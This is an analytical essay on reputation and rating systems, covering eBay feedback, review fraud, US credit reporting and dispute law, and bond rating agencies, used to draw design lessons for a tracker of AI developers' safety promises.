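Resnick and his co-authors cite an earlier study in which sellers received negative ratings on only 1% of eBay sales. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood analysed about 51,000 auctions of rare coins, including those in which one or both sides left no rating. According to Bolton and his co-authors, they estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions. The estimate depends on assumptions about why people stay silent, but even if the true figure were half that, most of the dissatisfaction would not have appeared in the public ratings.

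The usual percentage of positive ratings leaves out buyers who leave no rating. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found a simple way to account for them. Their measure, effective percent positive, divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales.

Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales. One has 90 positive ratings and one negative, while the other has 60 positive ratings and none negative. The second seller scores slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of ratings that are positive (100% against 99%), but the first scores much higher on the new measure, the share of sales that received a positive rating (90% against 60%).

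Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure by changing eBay's search results so that some buyers saw more sellers who scored well on it. Chicago Booth reports that these buyers were significantly more likely than a control group to buy on eBay again, so buyers who left no rating had still provided useful information about quality. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) explains why eBay itself would want this information. A bad sale also affects how the buyer sees the platform, and some unhappy buyers leave without rating anyone, so one careless seller can drive customers away from honest sellers.

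The same may happen with AI promises, because a company that breaks one can make people doubt its rivals' promises too. Developers that keep their promises therefore have some reason to support a good tracker.

A tracker should also report how many promises it could not judge. A record of nine promises kept out of ten is much less impressive if the company made forty and the tracker found enough evidence to judge only ten. But the tracker should not count the other thirty as broken. A missing rating is a bad sign on eBay because satisfied buyers usually leave one, whereas an AI developer can have good reasons for secrecy.

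### Why scores drift upwards

Ratings can also become less useful as a marketplace ages. Average scores rose sharply in an online labour market where employers rate the people they hire. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) found that employers had become more satisfied, but attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise in scores to employers lowering their standards. Slides for *Reputation Inflation*, a later version of the research, describe a dataset of more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years.

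Rating inflation reinforces itself. Suppose most workers receive four stars out of five, so an employer can give four stars without hurting anyone. Some generous employers start giving five, and the average rises to four and a half. Four stars now look like a complaint, so employers who don't want to damage a worker's prospects also give five. Eventually nearly everyone has five stars, and employers can no longer tell the best workers from the adequate ones. *Reputation inflation*, published in 2022, points out that ratings work because they can harm the person rated, and that raters inflate them to avoid causing that harm.

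The platform later introduced private feedback. Employers were candid while it stayed private, but scores began to inflate when the platform made them public.

A tracker's scorers don't hire the companies they judge, so they should feel less of this pressure. They may still feel some if they know the company's safety staff, or if they worry that a harsh verdict will embarrass employees who are trying to improve it. Anonymity would not solve this, because the published verdict would still hurt the people the scorers want to protect.

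Precise questions leave less room for grade inflation. A generous scorer can turn a C into a B, but would have to lie to say that xAI published its framework by May 10, 2025. For questions of degree, a tracker could have its scorers regrade a few old cases each year without seeing the original grades. If the same evidence now earned higher grades, their standards would have slipped.

### Bought and planted reviews

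Resnick and his co-authors planted fake negative ratings on eBay. They had to buy something first, because eBay accepts ratings only from people who have completed a transaction. One new seller received two of these ratings within a minute, both from accounts with no ratings of their own, and the researchers later admitted that this may have looked suspicious.

Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier looked for fake hotel reviews by comparing TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel, with Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it. Hotels near small independent hotels had more negative reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than other hotels did. This is probably because an independent owner keeps all the profit from damaging a neighbour, while a large chain risks its whole brand if it is caught posting fake reviews.

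Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied Boston restaurants on Yelp, whose software had filtered out about 16% of reviews as suspicious. Suspicious favourable reviews were more common for restaurants with weak reputations and less common for chains. Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so the 16% is not an exact measure of fraud.

Requiring reviewers to have bought the product doesn't stop a determined seller from faking reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, typically refunding the price in return for a five-star review. These reviewers had bought the products, so a purchase check would not have excluded them. Ratings and sales rose at first. After the sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests the fake reviews had misled real customers.

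Language models have since made it almost free to write a convincing fake review. The Federal Trade Commission's rule against fake reviews, in force since October 2024, covers those written by AI. Platforms can no longer rely much on clumsy or repetitive wording to spot fakes, so it is more important to check whether reviewers bought the product and whether the seller paid them.

A tracker of AI promises can avoid most of this by not letting the public vote on verdicts. But anyone can still send it a forged memo, and a developer's rivals would benefit from a "broken" verdict, just as an independent hotel benefits from a neighbour's bad review. The tracker should treat anonymous tips as leads and confirm where a document came from before relying on it.

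### Erased records and new names

Sellers can also manipulate a record by removing the bad parts. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) analyses a large population of strangers who meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each sees only the other's record. Pei proves that if people can erase entries and stay in the game long enough, they will almost never cooperate.

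The proof relies on the fact that a player who can erase today's entry can always show yesterday's record again, so his prospects never get worse, even if he cheats. He will therefore cooperate only if doing so improves his prospects enough to make up for what he gives up by cooperating.

Leaving aside the discounting in Pei's model, suppose the best possible record is worth 100 more to a seller than an empty one, and each honest act lowers the seller's profit by 5. The seller will then act honestly only when doing so raises the value of the record by at least 5. Since that value never falls and can't rise by more than 100, the seller will act honestly at most 20 times, which is a tiny share of thousands of sales.

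Adding false entries has a similar effect if honest behaviour sometimes produces a bad entry. If the genuine entries are always accurate, cooperation can survive, because a cheat can add praise but can't remove the evidence against him. Missing documents are therefore a greater threat to a tracker than flattering blog posts, provided that the tracker's own verdicts are accurate.

Honest companies also suffer when others can erase their records. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) shows that even a small share of firms with this ability can destroy most of what a long-lived honest firm would gain from its reputation. Customers can't tell whether a firm's record is clean because it behaved well or because it erased the bad parts, so an honest firm can stand out only by having a long good record, which takes a long time to build. A developer that intends to keep its promises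 should therefore want an outside archive that neither it nor its rivals can edit.

An eBay seller who couldn't erase a bad record could abandon it by registering under a new name and starting again at zero. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in a 2001 article on "cheap pseudonyms". Suppose a seller gains $10 by cheating and buyers treat a new account as well as an established one. The seller can cheat, open a new account and repeat. To make this unprofitable, buyers have to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, badly enough that starting again costs at least $10.

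OpenAI can't disappear and return as an unknown company, because it would have to leave behind its brand, customers and data centres. Trackers therefore have little need to penalise newcomers, and can write "no record yet". Partial fresh starts are easier. Zhipu became Z.ai after signing the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI now has two overlapping safety frameworks. A tracker should keep a company's old entries on its record when it changes its name, merges or adopts new policies.

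### How far back a record should reach

If buyers can see only a seller's recent conduct, the seller can cheat, behave well until the record is clean, and then cheat again. If buyers see only the last five sales, for example, five honest sales clear the record.

Buyers may keep buying even if they understand this pattern. A buyer who sees four honest sales after a bad one can expect another, because the seller needs only one more for a spotless record. Trust keeps rising until the seller exploits it by cheating the next buyer.

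Keeping everything forever can also cause trouble. In the model that Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, set out, sellers change between good and bad over time. Let *μ* be the share of good sellers and *φ* the rate at which a seller's quality is redrawn at random. The probability that a seller is good at time *t* after a bad sale, if there have been no sales since, is

*μ*(1 − e^(−*φt*)).

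After a bad sale, buyers' estimate of the chance that the seller is good starts at zero and climbs towards the share of all sellers who are good, but never exceeds it. Suppose that share is 40%, a good product is worth $20 to the buyer and a bad one nothing, and the seller needs at least $10. However long ago the bad sale was, buyers will never offer more than 40% of $20, or $8. The seller can't sell anything, and so can't earn a new rating. Every good seller eventually has a bad spell, so permanent records gradually shut down the whole market.

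Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo propose keeping negative ratings for a long time, though not forever, and deleting positive ones quickly. Long-lasting negative ratings keep most bad sellers out of the unrated group, while deleting positive ratings returns good sellers to it. Once more than half of the unrated sellers are good, buyers will pay the $10 and try them. The best length depends on the market, and a longer record is not always better. Kaya and Roy (2020), using a different model, also found that the gains from trade do not always rise as records get longer.

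The argument for deleting old ratings is much weaker for AI developers. It depends on buyers refusing to deal with anyone who has a bad record, but a broken safety promise is unlikely to drive away all of a developer's customers. So the developer will go on releasing models and making promises, and will have many chances to show that it has improved.

Promises about AI also last longer than postcard sales. If a tracker had deleted entries after two years, Anthropic's September 2023 promise to pause would have disappeared from it five months before the company withdrew the promise. Trackers should keep every entry and its date, and show recent conduct separately so readers can give less weight to decisions made under earlier management.

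## Consumer credit reports in the United States

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep records of how about 200 million Americans repay their debts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to dispute what these credit bureaus report about them. The bureaus' experience shows how much such a right can help the person being judged, and how it can fail.

### How a credit file is built

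About 30,000 lenders, debt collectors, public offices and others voluntarily supply information to the credit bureaus, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). Each bureau tries to match every item to the right person by name, address, birth date and Social Security number. Because some lenders omit or mistype the Social Security number, a bureau will accept an item with the wrong number if the other details match well enough, which can put one person's unpaid debt in another person's file.

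The bureaus sell reports based on these files to lenders, often with a credit score that predicts how reliably the person will repay. The best-known score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850. A low score can mean a higher interest rate or no loan at all.

Lenders supply much of the information in credit reports and also buy the reports. The consumers described in them are not the bureaus' customers, and one who distrusts Experian can't move their file to a more careful bureau. Lenders want accurate reports, since a false default can lead them to reject a good borrower. But a few mistakes among thousands of applicants harm a lender less than one mistake harms a person who is refused a mortgage because of it.

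### What the law requires

Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". A bureau that follows such procedures can still report something false without breaking the rule.

Suppliers of information have duties too. Congress added them after the FTC had for years received more complaints about errors in these reports than about anything else, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Furnishers' Compliance Obligations for Consumer Credit Information Under the FCRA and ECOA*. A supplier must not report information that it knows or has good reason to believe is wrong, and it must correct mistakes it discovers. A bank that reports a missed payment must tell the customer in writing within 30 days. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must also tell the applicant, who then has a reason to check the report.

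Consumers can dispute an item free of charge. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives the bureau these deadlines:

| What the bureau must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Pass the dispute and all relevant information to the supplier | 5 business days |
| Finish investigating, with the supplier's answer | 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends relevant new information |
| Send the consumer the result in writing | 5 business days after finishing |
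| Explain how it checked the item, if the consumer asks | 15 days after the request |
| Warn the consumer that a deleted item has returned | 5 business days after its return |

The bureau must correct or delete any item that is wrong or unverifiable. It can restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that the item is accurate. If the bureau keeps a disputed item, the consumer can add a short statement to the file, and later reports containing the item must include that statement or a fair summary of it. After a deletion, the consumer can have the bureau notify employers who received the report in the past two years and anyone else who received it in the past six months.

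Under the U.S. Code, only federal and state officials can enforce a supplier's duty to report accurately, so consumers cannot sue a supplier merely for reporting something false. They can sue, but only if the supplier fails to investigate a dispute forwarded by a bureau. Someone who complains only to the lender does not have that right.

Credit bureaus must remove most negative items from reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. These limits don't apply to reports for loans of $150,000 or more, or for jobs paying at least $75,000. Congress last raised those amounts in 1996, so many ordinary mortgages now qualify for the exception.

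### How many reports contained errors

The FTC's main study of accuracy, completed in 2012, followed 1,001 people as they checked their reports. Researchers drew a random sample from the bureaus' databases. People with low credit scores were more likely to have errors but less likely to take part, so the researchers sent them more invitations and offered them $75, compared with $25 for people with above-average scores.

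Each participant reviewed their credit reports by phone with a researcher. When they found a possible error that could affect the participant's score, the researcher drafted a dispute letter for the participant to sign and send to the bureau. The letter did not reveal that the participant was in a study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new copies of the disputed reports, and the company behind FICO recalculated the scores.

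Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) reported a possible error that mattered, and 206 (21%) had at least one report changed. Scores rose for 120 people and fell for nine. The increase moved 52 participants (5%) into a better credit tier, where they might get a cheaper car loan. The same share of 200 million people would be about 10 million.

The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the bureaus, stresses that "just" 5% of people had errors that could make them pay more. It also cites a 2011 study that it calls independent, although the FTC notes that the association funded it. That study counted errors per report, while the FTC counted people with an error in any of their three reports. If errors occurred independently in each report, the FTC's 21% of people would correspond to about 7% of reports.

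A tracker of AI promises should publish both the percentage of its verdicts that are wrong and the percentage of companies with at least one wrong verdict. If it gets 2% of its verdicts wrong and publishes 30 for each company, about 45% of the companies will have at least one wrong verdict.

The FTC treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the item. This could overstate the number of errors, because a bureau must delete an item that nobody can verify, even if it is true. It could also understate the number, because a bureau may uphold a false item, and people have little reason to dispute a mistake that helps them.

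A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people who had disputed items that the bureaus left unchanged. Thirty-seven (31%) now accepted that the original information was right. The other 84 still believed something was wrong, but only 38 planned to keep disputing it. People who run a tracker should therefore expect some objections to its verdicts to be mistaken, and should not assume that a company has accepted a verdict because it stops arguing.

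Some errors are hard for consumers to find. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports a settlement over a coding error that caused Equifax to send lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022. A consumer who checked only the debts listed in their file might have found nothing to dispute. A tracker that combines its verdicts into a score should publish the calculation so that companies can check it as well as the verdicts.

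### Why a dispute can change nothing

The bureaus send disputes to suppliers through an automated system called eOscar, which reduces the consumer's complaint to a standard code, such as one meaning that the account belongs to someone else. The supplier compares the code with its own records and replies. If those records contain the mistake, the supplier will probably confirm it.

Until the industry upgraded its eOscar system around 2013, lenders often decided disputes without seeing the documents consumers had sent, such as a cancelled cheque that could prove they had paid a debt. The upgraded system passed these documents on to lenders and required lenders to look at them.

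In the FTC's study, four out of five people who filed disputes got at least one change to their credit reports, so disputing an item was often worthwhile, at least with a researcher's help. But these changes do not show that the bureaus investigated. When suppliers admitted their mistakes, a bureau could have made the same changes by forwarding every dispute to the supplier and accepting its answer.

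Consumers also reported poor communication. Of the 121 people interviewed, 49 said the bureau never told them it was leaving the item unchanged. Another 56 remembered hearing from the bureau, but 29 of them said it gave no explanation. They were recalling events from about a year earlier, so the true figures may be lower. Still, a consumer who doesn't know why a dispute failed can't tell what evidence to send next.

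### The case against Experian

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Experian over its handling of disputes. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, Experian routinely forwarded disputes to the company that had supplied the information and adopted its answer, even when Experian had evidence that the supplier was unreliable. The CFPB also alleges that Experian failed to recognise deleted debts when a new supplier, such as a collector that had bought the debt, reported them, so the debts returned to people's files.

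The FTC checked 202 people's corrected credit reports a year later and found that a deleted item had returned for only two of them. That evidence is more than a decade old, though, and even a 1% rate could affect many people at a company that handles disputes nationwide.

The case has moved slowly, partly because the presidential administration changed. In March 2025 a judge refused the CFPB's request to pause the lawsuit while the bureau's new acting director reviewed it, according to Law360. Experian called the suit an "attempt to legislate through enforcement" and said it came too late. The judge dismissed the suit that August because a different Experian company had signed the agreement extending the deadline to sue. She let the CFPB amend its complaint, and in October she allowed the revised version to proceed.

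In January 2026 the court struck out one of five defences the CFPB had challenged, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). In July 2026, eighteen months after the CFPB sued, the two sides were still gathering evidence and no court had decided whether the CFPB's main allegations were true.

The CFPB can still bring such cases but has dropped many of them. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) counts six other credit-reporting enforcement actions that the agency dismissed. The CFPB said in its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) that it had closed 76% of its supervisory actions and "significantly scaled down" its examinations. Consumers can still sue, and federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection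 Suits To 10-Year High*.

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). The increase is therefore poor evidence that credit reports became less accurate. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, so outsiders won't be able to test the agency's explanation by searching new complaints for copied wording.

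### What happens when a bankruptcy disappears

The ten-year limit on reporting bankruptcies gives people a fresh start but hides information from lenders. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, measured the effect using Experian data on about 44,000 past bankrupts and 20,000 other consumers. Because the law sets the date on which a bankruptcy disappears from the report, a jump in someone's credit score at that point is unlikely to come from a new job or better health.

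After the bankruptcy came off their credit reports, past bankrupts with the best scores moved ahead of another 19% of the general population in credit score, and their bank card limits rose by about $1,800. Those with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, probably because lenders could see other reasons to refuse them.

The improvement in scores lasted less than a year. After 18 months, scores were about 10 points lower than would have been predicted from the original scores, which included the bankruptcy. In a larger group, people whose bankruptcy flag was removed later had about $8,200 more debt than predicted and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concluded that hiding the bankruptcy had led lenders to give these people too much credit.

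However, Musto's long-run comparison was with people who had no bankruptcy on file. If FICO scores already understated the risk of past bankrupts, some of them would have done worse than predicted even if the bankruptcy flag had stayed on their reports. Musto also noted that the prospect of a clean record might encourage people to handle credit carefully in the years before the flag is removed, or make them more willing to file for bankruptcy.

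Removing bad records can also hurt people who never had one. In 2017 the bureaus deleted court judgments and other public records, except bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that card limits rose by 6% for people whose records were deleted. Among people with no record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where such records had been common, because lenders could no longer tell them apart from others there who had defaulted.

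The case for forgiveness is stronger when employers use the information. In Sweden, Bos and Liberman found that people whose past defaults were removed from their credit reports sooner were more likely to have a job and earned more. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found no effect on jobs or earnings when bankruptcy flags were removed from American reports. It also found that a bankruptcy no longer shown on the report strongly predicted trouble with credit but did not predict how people fared at work. Knowing about an old bankruptcy is therefore useful to a lender, but an employer has little reason to ask about it.

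An AI developer has a weaker claim to forgiveness than someone who went bankrupt after an illness. American law also allows credit reports to include older information when the stakes are high, such as for large loans, and a promise about catastrophic risk matters far more than a mortgage. A tracker that keeps every entry could still move old breaches off a company's main page on the tracker after the company has kept its promises for several years. This would give companies a reason to improve while letting readers see the full record.

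### Rules a tracker could adopt

A tracker could give a company 30 days to reply to a draft verdict, then publish the verdict with or without a reply. Like a credit bureau, it could allow another 15 days if the company sends relevant new evidence. Thirty days may be too long when a company has just released a dangerous model. In that case the tracker could publish the documents immediately and mark the verdict as pending.

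Whoever rules on a dispute should read everything the company sent and explain the result in writing. Credit bureaus receive so many disputes that they are tempted to automate the reviews, but a tracker with a few hundred entries can have a person read each dispute.

Those who supply evidence should have duties too. A tracker can't impose legal duties, but it can ask an outside evaluator to name a person who will correct errors and answer questions by a deadline. Corrections also need to reach everyone who used the original information. Under the credit-reporting rules, a supplier that finds a mistake while investigating a dispute must tell every national bureau it sent the item to. A tracker could likewise notify other trackers that used its evidence and reporters who quoted its verdict. Otherwise a withdrawn accusation could reappear in someone else's scorecard, just as a deleted debt can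 reappear on a credit report when a new collector reports it.

The rule on unverifiable items needs more care. A tracker should withdraw a "broken" verdict that depends on a leaked memo nobody can authenticate. But if the developer declines to provide evidence that only it has, the tracker should change the verdict to "cannot be determined" and record the refusal, so that developers can't clear their records by withholding evidence.

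The company's reply beside each verdict can be short, like a consumer's statement in a credit report. A limit of about 100 words would be enough, because the tracker can link to a longer answer on the company's website.

Developers need much less protection than consumers. Half of the people in the FTC's follow-up who still believed their reports were wrong planned to drop their disputes, often because they lacked time or no longer cared enough. OpenAI has lawyers, a press office and millions of users who read its announcements. An unlimited right of appeal would let a company exhaust a small tracker by repeatedly contesting every verdict. Lenders may refuse a direct dispute that repeats one they have already investigated, if they explain why, and a tracker should have the same right.

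## Bond rating agencies

Credit bureaus sell their reports to lenders, but bond rating agencies collect most of their fees from the borrowers they grade. Economists' studies of this arrangement are some of the best evidence on capture.

A company or government that borrows by selling bonds usually has an agency rate them first. Ratings run from AAA, for borrowers almost certain to repay, down to D, for those in default. Investors call bonds rated BBB- or higher investment grade and the rest speculative grade, or junk. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business.

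Bond ratings began without official backing in 1909, when John Moody published a book that graded most listed railroad bonds, largely from public information. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher return to hold it. This is an encouraging precedent for a tracker of AI developers' promises, which would also work mostly from public documents and have no legal power.

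### Why the borrower pays

Moody's switched in 1970 from charging investors for ratings to charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. S&P followed in July 1974. Charging investors is difficult because anyone can use a rating for free once it is public. But issuers pay less interest when their bonds are rated higher, so they have reason to prefer a generous agency to an accurate one.

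*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to measure how charging issuers affected ratings. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

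*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers an explanation more favorable to the agencies, which is that an agency under contract can learn things from the issuer that outsiders don't know. After the switch, issuer-paid agencies' default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. Both explanations may be partly right, since a rating can be better informed and still a little too generous.

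### When a generous rating pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models when an agency will inflate a rating. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency receives a signal of which kind the investment is, which is correct with probability *e*. The agency then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays the fee *F* only if it decides to publish the rating. Since no issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, an honest bad rating earns the agency nothing.

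If the agency calls an investment good despite a bad signal, and the investment defaults, investors discover the deception and ignore the agency from then on. This costs the agency *R* in future profits. After a bad signal, the investment really is bad with probability *e*, and then defaults with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *epR*. The agency inflates the rating when

*F* > *epR*.

Suppose *e* = 0.8, *p* = 0.25 and *R* = $5 million. The expected loss is $1 million, so a fee of $600,000 is too small to tempt the agency. If a boom cuts the default probability to 0.1, the expected loss falls to $400,000 and the same fee is enough to tempt it. Booms also attract more investors who take ratings at face value. An issuer can charge these investors more for a bad investment with a good rating, so the agency can charge the issuer more for the rating.

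A tracker paid by AI developers would be more tempted than a bond rating agency to favor its clients, because a broken promise may stay hidden inside the company, whereas a default is public. If only one in twenty wrongful "kept" verdicts ever came to light, getting caught would have to cost the tracker at least $20 in future income for every $1 in fees gained from such verdicts for honesty to pay.

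A tracker paid by AI developers would also have very few clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American rating agencies, bars them from rating a client that provides 10% or more of their annual net revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). A tracker paid equally by the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would get 11% of its revenue from each, so it would break this rule with every client.

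In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small agency, temporarily from the rule after one client had asked it for an unusually large number of ratings. Stenlund (2026) reported in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* that Egan-Jones had issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about one every two working days for each analyst. The SEC questioned whether the firm had the resources to rate government debt and asset-backed securities as well, and in August it declined to register Egan-Jones for either. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to be able to address any concerns.

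### Downgrades that cost the client money

The interest rate on some loans rises if the borrower's credit rating falls. Disney took out a $2.25 billion credit line with such a term in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have increased its costs by up to $225,000 a year.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, used these differences to test whether agencies protect their clients. Agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more. The pattern held within individual loans, so it doesn't simply reflect which companies chose such contracts. It also held after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly hide their troubles.

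The effect stayed about as strong from 2001 to 2016. Herpfer and Maturana found no evidence that it weakened after S&P and Moody's paid large settlements over inflated mortgage ratings and renewed their promises of impartiality. Banks that made these loans charged more interest when a downgrade would be costly, which suggests they knew about the bias. They also sold such loans more often. Later buyers, who knew the least about the agencies' incentives, demanded much less compensation for the bias and therefore lost the most.

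### Choosing the best of several ratings

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest, by asking several for a rating and publishing only the best. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, as saying, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

Suppose two agencies score a bond, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The average gap between the scores is 2*σ*/√π, or about 1.13*σ*. The higher score lies half of that gap above the midpoint between them, and the midpoint is right on average. If the issuer publishes only the higher score, it is therefore too high by

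*σ*/√π ≈ 0.56*σ*

on average. With the best of three, the excess rises to 3*σ*/(2√π), or about 0.85*σ*. For a bond that deserves 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the published score would average 65.6 with two agencies and 68.5 with three.

AI developers can do the same for free by citing only their most favorable scorecards. Anthropic, for example, could quote its B- from the Seoul tracker and omit its C+ from the AI Safety Index. If three trackers made independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, quoting the highest score would add 8.5 points on average. Trackers share some of their evidence, so their errors are probably correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the gain to about 6 points. But the trackers also measure different things, which gives a developer more varied scores to choose from.

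Readers can look up the scorecards that a developer leaves out, and a tracker can help by linking to them. Private audits are a bigger problem, because a developer could hire three auditors, publish the most favourable report and never mention the others. Six companies have signed a commitment built around independent audits, so the people running a tracker should ask each company how many audits it commissioned and how many it published.

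In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, persuaded the three big agencies to charge in advance for rating mortgage securities, whatever the result. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still hide a bad rating. They would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating. They warn that an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so somebody has to check its methods.

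### When more raters help

Competition usually hurts companies that sell bad products, and regulators long hoped that it would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by studying Fitch's growth. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its growth varied widely between industries.

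Where Fitch gained more market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. In one test, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, junk-rated companies were only 2.2 times as likely to default.

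Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition from Fitch reduced the profits S&P and Moody's could expect from a good reputation, which gave them less reason to protect it. Another possible explanation is that Fitch grew in industries where default was hard to predict, but this is probably wrong, because accounting figures predicted default just as well in those industries as in others.

Competition from an agency paid by investors can improve the ratings of an agency paid by issuers. Egan-Jones used to sell its ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Managers of firms covered by Egan-Jones also voluntarily disclosed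 more bad news, according to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*.

Investor-paid ratings are not necessarily better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Several AI trackers could therefore keep one another honest, as long as they don't compete for the developers' money.

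### Analysts who join the firms they rate

Rating agency analysts often leave for better-paid jobs at the firms they rate. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before moving, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other firms they covered.

The hope of a better job can also make analysts more careful. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 of their ratings of mortgage bonds and other securitised debt issued between 2000 and 2009. It measured accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later had to adjust each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank.

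Accurate analysts might be more talented, so Kempf also looked at how the same analyst's accuracy changed with their job prospects. She measured those prospects through swings in banks' hiring and through departures by colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other products. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44%.

But Kempf found signs of favouritism too. Optimism about one bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though not at banks in general. According to ProMarket's account of her research, analysts also became less accurate about their future employers' securities shortly before they left. Kempf concludes that banning analysts from joining firms they have recently rated would do less harm than banning all such moves.

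The same rule would suit a tracker of AI promises, whose staff will often have the skills that developers want. The tracker could bar scorers from joining a company they had judged in the past year and, if a scorer left anyway, have someone else recheck their verdicts. American rating agencies already have to do these reviews. The benefit for accuracy is less certain, because employers can reward good judgement only if they can see it, and a tracker's errors may never come to light as Moody's did through later corrections and losses.

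### What the reforms after 2008 achieved

Many mortgage securities with top ratings failed in the financial crisis. In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier to punish agencies for inaccurate ratings. American agencies must also disclose their methods and how well their past ratings performed. The SEC examines the agencies and publishes its main findings every year.

Another reform was to separate the staff who sell ratings from those who decide them. In 2013 the SEC found that four smaller agencies had failed to separate them, and that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods (Carrier Management, 2013). The SEC didn't name any of them, so investors couldn't tell which agencies' ratings to distrust.

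Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied corporate ratings from 2006 to 2012 and concluded that the greater legal risk had made agencies too harsh. The odds that a bond was rated junk but did not default within a year were 1.84 times as high after the Act as before. Most junk bonds do not default in any given year, so many of these ratings were probably reasonable. But investors also seemed to take downgrades less seriously. Bond prices fell by an average of 0.65% in response to a downgrade after the Act, compared with 1.02% before it.

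The results differ for other borrowers. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of state governments became higher and more stable, with fewer downgrades. The Dodd-Frank Act also limited what companies could tell agencies privately, and *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit* (2017) found that this delayed downgrades.

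An AI tracker's legal risk differs from a rating agency's, because a developer might sue over a "broken" verdict but would be very unlikely to sue over an undeserved "kept" one. Greater liability would therefore make a tracker more lenient, and readers would learn less from a "kept" verdict.

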